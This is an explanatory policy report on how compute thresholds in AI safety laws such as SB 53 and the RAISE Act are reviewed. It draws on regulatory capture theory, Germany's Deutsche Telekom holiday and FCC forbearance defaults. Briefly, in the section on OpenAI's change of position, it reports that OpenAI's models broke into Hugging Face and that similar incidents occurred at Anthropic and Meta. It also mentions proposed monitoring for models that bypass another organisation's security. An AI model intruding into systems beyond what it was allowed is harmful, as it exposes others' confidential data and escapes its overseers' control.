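These federal doctrines do not apply to California's or New York's agencies in the same way. *Loper Bright* rests on the federal Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies. The major questions doctrine guides how judges read acts of Congress, and the federal limit on delegation concerns the division of power between Congress and the president. State courts look to their own state's constitution and statutes to decide how much power the legislature may give a state agency.

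California's courts are fairly generous about delegation. The Legislature must settle the basic policy and give adequate direction. When it has delegated the power to make a rule, judges mainly ask whether the rule is within that power and reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose. The July version of SB 53 set out an aim, factors and limits for the Attorney General's power, so that power would have had a good chance of surviving a court challenge. The Legislature kept the decision for itself, although no court had required it to.

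New York has a stricter precedent in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which the state's highest court struck down the Public Health Council's ban on smoking in many indoor public places. The council had general authority over public health, but it had written its own smoking rules after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on a law, and had included exemptions based on economic and social concerns. The court held that the council had crossed from administration into lawmaking. If the RAISE Act's new office lowered the compute line by rule, a developer could use this case to challenge it, because legislators considered the definition in March 2026 and settled on 10^26.

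## How incumbents influence a review

Whoever has the power to move a threshold will hear mostly from the companies it affects. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions are steered toward the interests of the firms it regulates, and it does not require bribery. Companies lobby the people who decide, offering arguments, draft wording and campaign money. They also employ many of the experts and hold much of the data, so officials may come to see a problem the way the industry's engineers do. Staff move between the regulator and the firms, and an official who hopes to work for a firm may go easy on it. Companies can also threaten to withhold investment. In May 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

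### Influence and capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of how industries influence regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which appeared in a journal published by AT&T. He argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that applies to them and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

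The industry tends to win because its gains are concentrated. Suppose a rule brings five companies $100 million each and costs 100 million customers $5 each. Total gains and losses are equal, but each company will pay a team of lawyers to keep the rule, while few customers will spend time fighting it to save $5. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight, and farmers with trucks wanted high ones. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

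Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), object that people often allege capture on thin evidence, assuming that the public lost because an industry got a decision it lobbied for. But the industry may have been right. AT&T spent two years pressing the FCC to end the company's dominant status, and the evidence on its rivals' spare capacity gave the FCC good reason to agree. To show capture, Carpenter and Moss require a contestable account of the public interest in the case, evidence that the industry intended and acted to change the policy, and evidence that its actions moved the policy away from the public interest.

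Regulatory capture can take two forms. Firms can use regulation to keep competitors out, as Stigler described, or they can weaken the regulation itself, which is called corrosive capture. Critics accuse large AI developers of both.

### Germany's regulatory holiday

In 2005 Deutsche Telekom, Germany's former telephone monopoly, was planning a faster broadband network called VDSL. The company would run fibre to street cabinets and move equipment there from its exchanges, leaving an average of less than 500 metres of copper wire between the equipment and a customer's modem (Picot, 2006). Peitz (2006) put the cost at more than €3 billion for 50 cities.

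Deutsche Telekom said it would make most of this investment only if it received a "regulatory holiday", a period in which it would not have to let rivals use the network. It wanted three years. It defended the request by pointing to jobs and investment, and the coalition government that took office on 22 November 2005 agreed, according to Tech Monitor. The government had its own interest in the company's profits, because the German state still owned about 32% of the shares.

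Viviane Reding, the European commissioner for telecoms, told the German economy minister in a letter that the exemption would violate EU law, as The Irish Times reported in *EC warns Germany over Deutsche Telekom*. The German cabinet approved the bill anyway in May 2006. Reding announced that she would start legal proceedings, according to United Press International's *In Brief* (2006).

Germany's telecoms regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, was meanwhile preparing to open Deutsche Telekom's broadband network, and rivals were complaining to Brussels, including Arcor, which was majority-owned by Vodafone. In August the Commission backed the regulator's plan and said that it had to include VDSL (Taipei Times, 2006). *EC Endorses German Regulatory Measure Which Will Open Markets*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the Commission's argument rested on market definition, because it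 saw VDSL as a substitute for services in the existing wholesale market. On 13 September the regulator ordered Deutsche Telekom to open the network unless it could show that VDSL offered products that customers could not otherwise get. The company had not shown this, according to Agence Europe's *German regulator, with Commission backing, applies measures adopted on Deutsche Telecom* (2006).

Parliament passed the exemption on 30 November. The new paragraph 9a of the telecoms law exempted "new markets" from regulation in principle, and defined them as markets for products that differed significantly from existing ones in, for example, quality, range or price. The regulator could regulate these markets only if a lack of regulation would hinder sustainable competition in the long term. Even then, it had to give particular weight to investment and innovation.

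The law took effect on 24 February 2007. Two days later the Commission sent Germany a formal warning with 15 days to answer instead of the usual two months, as the German broadcaster DW reported in *EU Takes on Telecom Law* (2007). The Commission sent a second warning in May and sued Germany in September.

The European Court of Justice ruled against Germany on 3 December 2009, in case C-424/07. The In-House Lawyer's *Commission victorious in ‘regulatory holiday’ action brought against Germany* sets out the reasoning. EU law left national regulators to define markets, decide whether each one needed regulation and balance the aims of the rules. The German parliament had settled these questions in advance by defining the market, making non-regulation the general rule, setting a stricter test for exceptions and putting one aim above the others. Germany pointed to a passage in the EU directive's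 preamble warning against "inappropriate obligations" in emerging markets. The Court held that the passage called for caution at most and did not create a general exemption.

In Germany, Deutsche Telekom, the government and a parliamentary majority were on the same side. The Commission could stop them because it had no stake in the company and could sue a member state. Only the Commission could bring this case, but the company's rivals had supplied complaints from the start, and EU procedure entitled them to comment on the regulator's drafts. The rivals also had money, and Vodafone backed one of them.

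By the time of the ruling, the exemption had been law for two years and nine months, almost the three years that the company had wanted. It is less clear how much Deutsche Telekom gained, because the regulator's access order predated the law and DW reported weak demand for the company's broadband, which one analyst blamed on high prices. The argument about investment still had influence after the case. Sixteen days after the judgment, a wider EU reform came into force that required regulators to consider investors' risk when ordering access. This was much weaker than an exemption, since the regulator still made the decision.

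It is also unclear whether Deutsche Telekom would have carried out its threat. Its network was running in ten cities by the time the law took effect, but the government had been promising an exemption for more than a year. A regulator facing a similar threat could ask for the company's internal investment plans, with and without the exemption, before making any concession.

### Why a developer might ask for a lower line

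Deutsche Telekom wanted fewer duties, but large AI developers can gain from moving a compute threshold in either direction. Raising it may exempt their models from the obligations, and lowering it may burden smaller competitors, a tactic that Salop and Scheffman analysed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983).

Much of the cost of complying with a safety law does not depend on a company's size. If that fixed cost is $20 million a year, it is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, 4% for one with $500 million and 40% for one with $50 million. If the largest company's models all exceed the current threshold of 10^26 FLOP, lowering it to 10^25 costs that company nothing more and may cost its rivals a great deal.

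A revenue floor can prevent most of this by exempting small companies, so it is the part of any such proposal to read first.

### Does 10^25 burden small firms?

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either has more than $500 million a year in AI revenue, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and engage an independent evaluator. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

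In October a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress became public. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he argued that small developers would struggle with costs that rich laboratories could absorb, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), which also puts the proposed threshold at about a hundredth of the compute of leading models.

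The financial tests answer much of this. In the table, all the companies are invented, and all their revenue comes from AI.

| Company | Largest model (FLOP) | Revenue | AI research spending | Duties under SB 53 | Duties under Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young start-up | 3 × 10^25 | $40 million | $200 million | None | None |
| Start-up with one very large model | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million | $400 million | Light | None |
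| Start-up that has grown | 3 × 10^25 | $600 million | $300 million | None | Full |
| Efficient large developer | 8 × 10^25 | $5 billion | $4 billion | None | Full |
| Rich laboratory with few sales | 2 × 10^26 | $10 million | $3 billion | Light | Full |

A company that meets neither financial test has no obligations under the framework, however much compute it uses. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching the revenue threshold. The framework would be less demanding than California's law for a start-up with one very large model. This assumes that the October draft kept the financial tests. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the draft represented the June proposals.

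Sacks's word "eventually" is easier to defend. At 2024 prices a training run of 10^25 operations cost around $10 million, and the price is falling, so the compute threshold will soon exclude few serious AI companies, and the financial tests will determine nearly alone which ones are covered. A company whose revenue starts at $60 million and doubles every year passes $500 million in just over three years. Some companies have grown faster. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, said in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, about three years after its founding. Adjusting the floor for inflation would not keep pace with such growth, although the agency could raise the floor at an annual review.

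The framework also leaves open whether a company "develops" a large model when it fine-tunes someone else's. If the original training run counts, a software company with $600 million in AI revenue could become a covered developer by adapting a free model. That would cover many more firms, but not most of Silicon Valley and no small ones.

### Does it hit Anthropic hardest?

McCandlish replied in December that lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would probably constrain Anthropic more than most other developers, since most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. The reasoning is sound if the figures are right. Suppose two developers have ten models each. One trains efficiently and has two models above 10^26 FLOP and eight between 10^25 and 10^26, while the other has eight above and two between. Lowering the threshold would bring in eight more models from the efficient developer and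 two more from its rival.

But the number of models is a poor guide to cost, because the framework requires a safety plan, six-monthly risk report and annual certification from each company, however many models it has. Anthropic already publishes much of this material. When it endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the law's requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. The grown start-up in the table above would have to build a compliance programme from nothing. Relative to its size, the change would probably cost it more than Anthropic, even if it had only one model between the two thresholds.

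McCandlish's disclosure also weakens Sacks's claim that 10^25 is far below the frontier. If some of the most capable models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold.

### The proposal in private

The bill was confidential until Politico obtained it and published a report on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises that report, and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) examines the bill's text. The bill was weaker than the public framework in several places.

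| Subject | Public framework, June | Confidential draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Suggests standards, licensing and public ratings | Evaluators certify themselves, and the Commerce Department may not set standards for them |
| Who pays the evaluators | Suggests government money or a pooled fund | Developers may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Blocking a dangerous model | Offers several options, including action by an agency or through a court | Commerce must persuade a federal court, which owes no deference to it or to the evaluators |
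| State laws | Congress should override them only with a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois |

Hashim also found improvements over a rival House bill, including good rules on company security. But the Commerce Department could never decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. A company can therefore support a low threshold today and still make the next revision harder.

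Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said congressional offices had wanted to see the framework's ideas as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company hoped would become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a draft bill is never a full wish list, but thinks this one showed the company would settle for too little. After a weekend of criticism, Cimino said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. Congress had adopted none of the draft, so this was an attempt at influence and cannot yet be called capture. The episode does show how much a company's private text can differ from its published one.

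### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. In June 2026 the company published a blueprint for federal regulation that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI was therefore moving toward the state laws before its models broke into Hugging Face in July.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Constantin, the company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and wanted developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

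This would fix one of the gaps the breach exposed, because developers would have to watch for intrusions that injure nobody, but it would leave the 10^26 threshold unchanged.

OpenAI had self-interested reasons for its request. It had just suffered an embarrassing incident, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar ones within days, so a new duty would fall on its competitors too. Those reasons don't make the request a bad one, and a legislator can judge the amendment by which incidents it would cover, without deciding whether OpenAI is sincere.

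### Evidence on influence in AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies shape regulation. Fifteen described agenda-setting (influencing which problems policymakers discuss), and 13 described direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned the management of information. Seven mentioned the deference that high-status companies receive, and seven mentioned influence over the media. The experts mostly worried that AI rules would be absent, weak or tilted toward some goals at the expense of others. The study records informed opinion in 2024, but 17 interviews cannot establish how often companies succeed.

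Later work has counted the companies that lobby and the committee seats that industry holds. OpenSecrets, which compiles American lobbying disclosures, found that 648 companies lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55% of the 143 members of the committee that writes technical standards for the EU's AI Act came from companies or consultancies. These figures measure effort and access. They don't show whether a committee full of engineers from industry would write good standards or standards that suit their employers.

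The removal of the Attorney General's updating power from SB 53 comes closer to meeting the standard Carpenter and Moss set, because the policy shifted after opponents objected. Nobody can know whether the public lost, because that depends on whether the Attorney General would have used the power well.

People also move between the bodies that write AI policy and the companies it covers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises California on how to carry out SB 53, including which companies it should cover. The author notes list 18 writers and advisers, several of whom have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic and Dean Ball is at OpenAI, while Michael Chen has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports under SB 53. According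 to the notes, all three finished their work on the report before they moved.

Such moves do not show whether anyone's advice was slanted, and research on other agencies is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. Those who left to defend companies had, on average, enforced the law more aggressively before leaving, perhaps to show their skill. Few people understand both frontier AI and law, so a ban on hiring from industry would leave a regulator short of staff.

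### Who would argue the other side?

In telecoms reviews, companies that need access to the incumbent's network have reason to challenge its case. MCI needed AT&T's local lines, and Arcor needed Deutsche Telekom's. Such companies have lawyers, economists and their own data, and they lose money if the regulator lifts the incumbent's obligations too soon, so the regulator doesn't have to find every weakness in the incumbent's case by itself. This check can fail, as it did when SBC bought AT&T, which then reversed its position on the special-access triggers.

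Nobody needs OpenAI's safety report the way Arcor needed access to telephone lines. The general public has the most to lose from a dangerous model, but Stigler would expect them not to take part in the review.

Smaller developers are the nearest equivalent to access seekers, and some might want strict duties for the largest companies. But many build their products on those companies' models, and others hope to cross the threshold themselves. They also know little about how much compute the leaders use. Large developers have the money and expertise to challenge one another, as the dispute over the 10^25 threshold shows, but they share an interest in secrecy.

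Insurers would have a financial reason to support a lower threshold if they had to pay for the damage that AI models cause, and they are used to pricing rare disasters. But the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. An insurer that has excluded AI losses has no such reason to take part in a review, and one that covers them pays only up to the policy's limit. Legislators could give insurers a stake by requiring developers to insure against these losses.

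Independent evaluators see more of the evidence than any other outsider. Under Anthropic's framework, they would receive unredacted risk reports and access to a developer's most capable models. But they would also have to keep a model's architecture, cost and size confidential, and very likely its training compute too. So they could not say publicly that a dangerous model is below the threshold, even though they are best placed to notice. A law could let them report compute figures in confidence to whoever reviews the threshold.

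Payment is another difficulty. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators who certify themselves to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits.

A funded public advocate is the most promising way to counter incumbents' influence, and California already has one for utilities. The state's Public Advocates Office argues for customers in cases before the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates telephone companies among others. The state also makes utilities pay the reasonable costs of outside groups that contribute substantially to a commission decision. Legislators could copy both arrangements for the annual review of SB 53's definitions. The outside groups would need some of the money in advance, since they cannot hire an engineer when repayment is uncertain and a year away. They would also need access to the confidential filings that contain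 the numbers under dispute.

Unpaid critics have had some success without any of this. Policy groups and writers got Anthropic's concession within days of seeing the draft, but they saw it only because somebody had leaked it.

### Safeguards

Anyone who lobbies FCC officials about a pending rule in a private meeting must generally file a public summary of their arguments within two business days, so opponents can answer before the decision. An AI agency could adopt this disclosure requirement at little cost and extend it to draft legal text. The requirement would not have exposed Anthropic's draft, which went to congressional offices. Nor would it cover lobbying of California's Legislature, which decides on the state's threshold. Lobbying disclosures usually show who paid whom and on which subject, but not the wording a company proposed.

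Cooling-off periods stop officials from going straight to work for the companies they regulated. California bars many former state officials from paid lobbying of their old agency for one year. If an agency reviews its threshold every year, someone who leaves just after one review can return as a lobbyist in time for the next, so two years would be a more useful minimum. Longer bans make recruitment harder in a field where companies pay far more than governments. For officials who come from industry, it makes more sense to require them to disclose past employers and shares, and to keep them out of decisions about a recent employer. Anthropic's framework suggests cooling-off periods for evaluators too, and randomly assigning highly rated evaluators to developers so that a company cannot choose a lenient one.

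Outside review was the most effective safeguard in the German case, and it is the hardest to copy. The Commission could overrule a national government that was protecting a national company. Under the AI Act, the Commission itself sets the compute threshold, and if it gave in to pressure to leave the threshold alone, Parliament and the Council would have no change to block. California has no outside reviewer for its definitions. An expert panel with access to the confidential figures could partly fill that role if the department had to publish the panel's opinion and respond to it. The panel would also have to work faster than the European case, where judgment came more than two years after the Commission sued.

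Companies can also influence an agency through its budget, because legislators can cut the funding of an agency that annoys a powerful industry. A levy on the covered developers is steadier than a yearly appropriation, but its design affects the threshold. If each company pays a fixed $2 million, an agency that lowers the threshold to cover 20 companies instead of 10 doubles its budget from $20 million to $40 million, and opponents will accuse it of doing so for the money. If the law instead fixes the total at $20 million, split equally, the agency gains nothing from a lower threshold, but the companies already covered do, because each one's share falls from $2 million to $1 million. Dividing the fixed total in proportion to revenue would make that gain small, since newly covered companies would mostly be the smaller ones.

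## How often to review, and what happens if no decision is made

A company that expects to lose a review can still gain by delaying it if the rule it prefers applies in the meantime. Whether delay helps the company depends on the regulator's deadline and on the default, which is the outcome if the regulator misses that deadline. Telecoms laws have used review periods of two, three and five years, with several defaults. In 2006 one of these defaults released Verizon from many of its broadband duties, although only two of the four sitting commissioners had voted for any release.

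### Five years in Europe, two in the United States

The EU's 2009 telecoms reform required national regulators to repeat each market review within three years. The 2018 Code extended this to five years to make regulation more stable and predictable, according to its preamble. A company that lays fibre expects to recover its investment over a long period, and under a three-year cycle its duties could change before it had finished building. Under the Code, regulators should still review a market earlier if it changes enough to need it. The Code also closes a loophole, because a regulator restarts the five years only if it reassesses the market definition and which companies have significant market power (SMP), not if it just adjusts the remedies.

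EU legislators expected some reviews to be late. The 2009 rules let a regulator seek up to three more years, and the Code allows one more year, in both cases only if the Commission does not object. A regulator that still misses the date can ask BEREC for help, and then has six months to produce a draft. According to the preamble, suing a member state over a late review may take too long to be useful. These provisions suggest that legislators had already seen late reviews, but they don't show how common those were.

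The Commission's own list of markets provides limited evidence on whether deadlines work. The Commission has adopted four versions, at intervals of four, seven and six years. The Code set a deadline of 21 December 2020 for the fourth, and the Commission adopted it on 18 December.

American law has a shorter cycle. Since 1998, the FCC has had to review all its rules on telecoms providers in every even-numbered year and repeal or modify any that competition has made unnecessary. The 1998 review led to about thirty proceedings to simplify or remove rules, though one commissioner, Harold Furchtgott-Roth, complained that the agency had not examined every rule. Later rounds consisted mostly of public comments and staff recommendations, and the large changes came from separate proceedings. In 2004 a federal appeals court accepted that the FCC may keep a rule without showing that it is indispensable.

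The two-year duty is also one-sided. The U.S. Code's *Competition in provision of telecommunications service* requires the FCC to determine whether a rule is "no longer necessary", but not whether it has become too weak. Six biennial reviews fell due between 2000 and 2010, while the FCC was using the special-access triggers. The duty did not require the FCC to use any of those reviews to look for places where the triggers had freed prices too early. An AI law that copied this wording would prompt its agency to raise the threshold but never to lower it.

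The statute also has no provision for what happens if the FCC skips a review, so the old rules continue. The agency's separate duty to review media ownership rules every four years has the same weakness. The FCC had not finished its 2018 review by September 2023, when a court gave it 90 days to do so. It finished in the last week of December.

### A petition that wins if nobody answers

Congress gave carriers a stronger tool in 1996, when it created the forbearance power. A petition goes through these steps:

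1. **The carrier files.** It asks the FCC not to apply certain rules or parts of the Communications Act to it or to its services.
2. **The FCC applies a three-part test.** The duty must be unnecessary for keeping charges and practices reasonable and free of unjust discrimination. It must also be unnecessary for protecting consumers, and dropping it must be consistent with the public interest. On this last point the FCC has to consider whether forbearance would promote competition.
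3. **The clock runs.** The FCC has one year from the day it receives the petition, and can add 90 days if it finds that it needs them to apply the test.
4. **The FCC decides, or the petition wins.** The agency may grant or deny all or part of the request, with written reasons. If it does not deny the petition in time, the law treats the petition as granted.

Defaults of this kind were rare. The FCC's *Petition to Establish Procedural Requirements to Govern Proceedings for Forbearance* (2009) counts more than 120 petitions since 1996, four of which took effect without a decision. Three of the four were narrow. Two concerned relay services, which help people with hearing or speech disabilities make calls, and one concerned payphone calls.

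But the default can change votes even when the FCC does decide. In 2005 the FCC considered a broad petition from SBC about internet-based services. Commissioners Michael Copps and Jonathan Adelstein had reservations about the wording of the order resolving it. They voted for the order anyway, explaining that without a decision SBC would have received everything it asked for. Commissioners who want to grant a petition can wait, but those who want to refuse it need a majority and may have to accept wording they dislike to get one.

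Companies can also sue over the deadline itself. The FCC granted part of a petition from Qwest about its network in Omaha. Qwest argued before the D.C. Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to the FCC, that the agency had acted too late and therefore had to grant the whole petition. The court left the FCC's order in place.

### Verizon's petition, 2004–2007

On 20 December 2004 Verizon asked the FCC to exempt its broadband services from Title II of the Communications Act, which sets out the duties of common carriers. It also asked for relief from the Computer Inquiry rules, which required telephone companies to make their transmission lines available to competing data services. Almost a year later, on 19 December 2005, the FCC extended its deadline for a decision to 19 March 2006, according to the agency's notice in Light Reading's *Verizon Gets FCC Relief*.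 The notice also records that Verizon amended its petition twice in February 2006.

One of the FCC's five seats was vacant, and the four commissioners split 2–2 on a draft order that would have granted part of the petition and refused the rest, so the draft failed. The two Republicans, including the chairman, Kevin Martin, supported relief, while the two Democrats feared higher prices and less choice, according to eWeek's *Court Backs FCC in Verizon Broadband Ruling*. No version won the support of three commissioners before the deadline passed on a Sunday. The next day the FCC announced that Verizon's petition had taken effect by operation of law.

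The default granted the petition in full, so Verizon received more relief than it would have under the draft on which the commissioners had split. It no longer had to connect with competing networks or negotiate just and reasonable terms for these services, as Vorman reported in *Court lets FCC Verizon broadband action stand*. The FCC issued no written order explaining why customers no longer needed those protections. Martin welcomed the relief as a way to encourage investment. Copps said it "erases decades of communications policy in a single stroke", according to InternetNews' *Verizon's Broadband Regulatory Relief*.

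Comptel, an association of rival carriers, had gone to court by 28 March. Converge Digest's *Comptel Challenges FCC's Broadband Relief for Verizon* (2006) reported its president's complaint that the default had given Verizon an exemption no other telecoms company in the country had. AT&T, BellSouth, Embarq, Frontier and Qwest then asked for similar treatment. The FCC, its empty seat now filled, answered them in 2007 and 2008 with written orders that granted only part of what they wanted. Verizon, whose petition had gone undecided, therefore got more relief than the companies whose petitions the agency had analysed.

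The challengers to the Verizon grant argued that the tied vote had denied the petition, because a tie normally leaves things as they are. If it had not, they said, the grant was an FCC decision without reasons, and the court should annul it as arbitrary. The D.C. Circuit's *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2007) rejected both arguments. The FCC acts by majority, so the tie had neither granted nor denied the petition. Congress had provided that a petition is granted if the agency does not deny it, so "Congress, not the Commission" had granted this one. The court therefore had no agency action to review.

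The judges relied on a similar case from 2004, in which the same court held that it could not review the FCC's failure to extend safeguards on the former Bell companies' long-distance business. Those safeguards lapsed three years after a company entered the market unless the FCC extended them. They happened to lapse for Verizon in Maryland, West Virginia and the District of Columbia on the day its broadband petition took effect, according to an FCC list of notices.

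The challengers also warned that commissioners could now avoid court review by leaving undecided any petition they wanted to grant. The court replied that this followed from the system Congress had chosen, and that nobody had shown bad faith. It conceded that its ruling would prevent courts from reviewing some of the hardest cases, since difficult petitions are the most likely to split the commissioners evenly.

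### The rules of 2009

Five smaller carriers asked the FCC in September 2007 to write proper procedures for these petitions. It adopted them in June 2009.

| Problem | New rule |
|---|---|
| Vague petitions, with arguments added later | The petition must be complete when filed, name every rule, service and area, and address each part of the test |
| Disagreement over who must prove what | The petitioner has the burden of proof throughout |
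| Votes at the last moment | On complex petitions, staff circulate a draft order 28 days before the deadline, and commissioners vote at least seven days before it |
| Lobbying in the final days | A quiet period covers the last two weeks |
| Withdrawal when a refusal looks likely | The petitioner needs the FCC's permission once ten business days have passed after replies are due |

The rule on withdrawal was a response to a practice the FCC called "Heads, I win; Tails, I withdraw". In May 2009, Verizon withdrew two petitions after the agency had spent 2,096 staff hours on them, at a cost of $149,772, and received more than 1,850 pages of comments. The FCC also worried that if companies could withdraw every petition they were about to lose, the published precedents would consist mostly of reasons for granting relief.

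The early vote gives a majority that rejects a draft a week to write its own order. It would not have helped in March 2006, when no option had a majority. The burden of proof does not solve this either, since a petitioner who persuades only half the commissioners still wins if the commission takes no further action. The FCC could not change that default because it is in the statute. A 2009 House bill would have removed it and required a decision, but the clause was still in the U.S. Code in March 2026.

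### How long should the interval be?

A simple model helps to show what a good interval depends on. It is an illustration, and its inputs are assumptions.

Suppose that a review sets the line correctly and the error then grows at a rate *g* a year. After *t* years the error is *gt*. Let its yearly cost be *k* times its square, so that doubling the error quadruples the harm. If the regulator reviews the line every *T* years, the error costs *kg*²*T*²/3 a year on average. Each review costs *C*, or *C*/*T* a year. The total is

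average yearly cost = kg²T²/3 + C/T

Frequent reviews reduce the first term and raise the second. The total is lowest where a small change in *T* alters both by the same amount, which gives

T* = (3C / 2kg²)^(1/3)

Suppose that five years is the right review interval for telecoms and that AI drifts eight times as fast, with the same *k* and *C*. The best interval for AI is then shorter by a factor of 8^(2/3) = 4, which makes it 15 months.

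Eight is only a guess. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, cites estimates that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about 60% a year. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell by about 5% a year between 1984 and 1994. As compound rates, the two differ by a factor of 19. With that factor, the formula would give an interval of about eight months. The comparison is loose, because a 10% error in a market share and a 10% error in a compute threshold may not do the same harm.

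The model so far assumes that a new line takes effect as soon as the regulator has its data. If there is a delay of *L* years in between, the line is already out of date on its first day, and the total becomes

average yearly cost = kg²(L² + LT + T²/3) + C/T

The *L*² term does not contain *T*, so more frequent reviews cannot reduce it. The table uses the AI figures above and sets the lowest possible cost with no delay at 100.

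| Delay from data to effect | Review every | Cost of error | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| 12 months | 15 months | 177 | 67 | 244 |
| 12 months | 11 months (the best interval for this delay) | 141 | 91 | 232 |
| 12 months | 6 months | 101 | 167 | 268 |
| 6 months | 15 months | 89 | 67 | 156 |
| 19 months | 12 months | 283 | 83 | 366 |

With a one-year delay, choosing the best review interval saves 5%, while halving the delay saves 36%. The last row uses the delay California would face if the Legislature changed the state's threshold through an ordinary bill in 2027. A regulator can recover part of the loss by setting the threshold to match where it expects the technology to be when the change takes effect, but the forecast would add its own errors.

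The model leaves out lobbying and companies' need to plan. Every review gives companies another chance to push the threshold in the wrong direction, so a review may fail to reset the error to zero, and its full cost is higher than what the regulator spends. A developer may also order chips and design a training run many months ahead, and a threshold change during that time can disrupt its budget. Accounting for these two factors would favour longer intervals. However, the model also treats errors in either direction as equally harmful, whereas an unregulated AI model that helps somebody kill fifty people does far more damage than unnecessary paperwork. Accounting for that difference would favour shorter intervals.

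### Timetables in AI law

California's yearly report comes close to the 15-month figure, but it is only advice to the California Legislature, and the threshold itself may stay unchanged for much longer.

The EU sets a minimum interval, rather than a maximum, for reviewing individual designations. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer whose model the Commission has individually designated as posing systemic risk can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision. The developer must give detailed new reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. This prevents the stream of repeat petitions that burdened the FCC. A request is not granted by default if the Commission fails to decide. The Act sets no minimum or maximum interval for reviewing the 10^25 threshold itself.

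A California bill would require much more frequent reviews. Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors. The bill concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may devote to this work, and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter. Developers would publish monthly reports on their use of computing power, and independent evaluators would check the reports.

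These limits restrict how a developer works, unlike a threshold, which decides who is covered. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them. Someone would have to keep that ranking up to date, and a developer in sixth place would have good reason to dispute it.

On the model's figures, a quarterly review would be best only if each review cost 1/125 as much, or if the technology drifted about eleven times faster still. The monthly reports would lower the cost, since the office would not have to start each quarter by collecting data. Faster drift is also possible, and the bill's supporters fear it. Procedure may be the harder obstacle, because an ordinary California regulation needs at least 45 days for public comment and can need 30 working days of legal review, which together take up almost the whole quarter. The office could keep to the schedule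 only if the bill gave it a shorter procedure.

### Fixed dates or events?

According to a second report on the bill, The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), the office could set limits only after a finding that AI was advancing at a pace that might threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The two accounts differ, but they are compatible if the finding first gives the office the power to set limits and quarterly adjustments follow. Neither report explains the sequence.

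Unlike a fixed schedule, a trigger of this kind does not require anyone to guess the rate of progress in advance. Suppose a law requires a review whenever the compute needed to match a reference model has halved. If that compute halves every year, the review comes after 12 months. If it falls threefold a year, the review comes after less than eight months, and if it falls fivefold, after about five. A yearly review would be on time in the first case and late in the other two.

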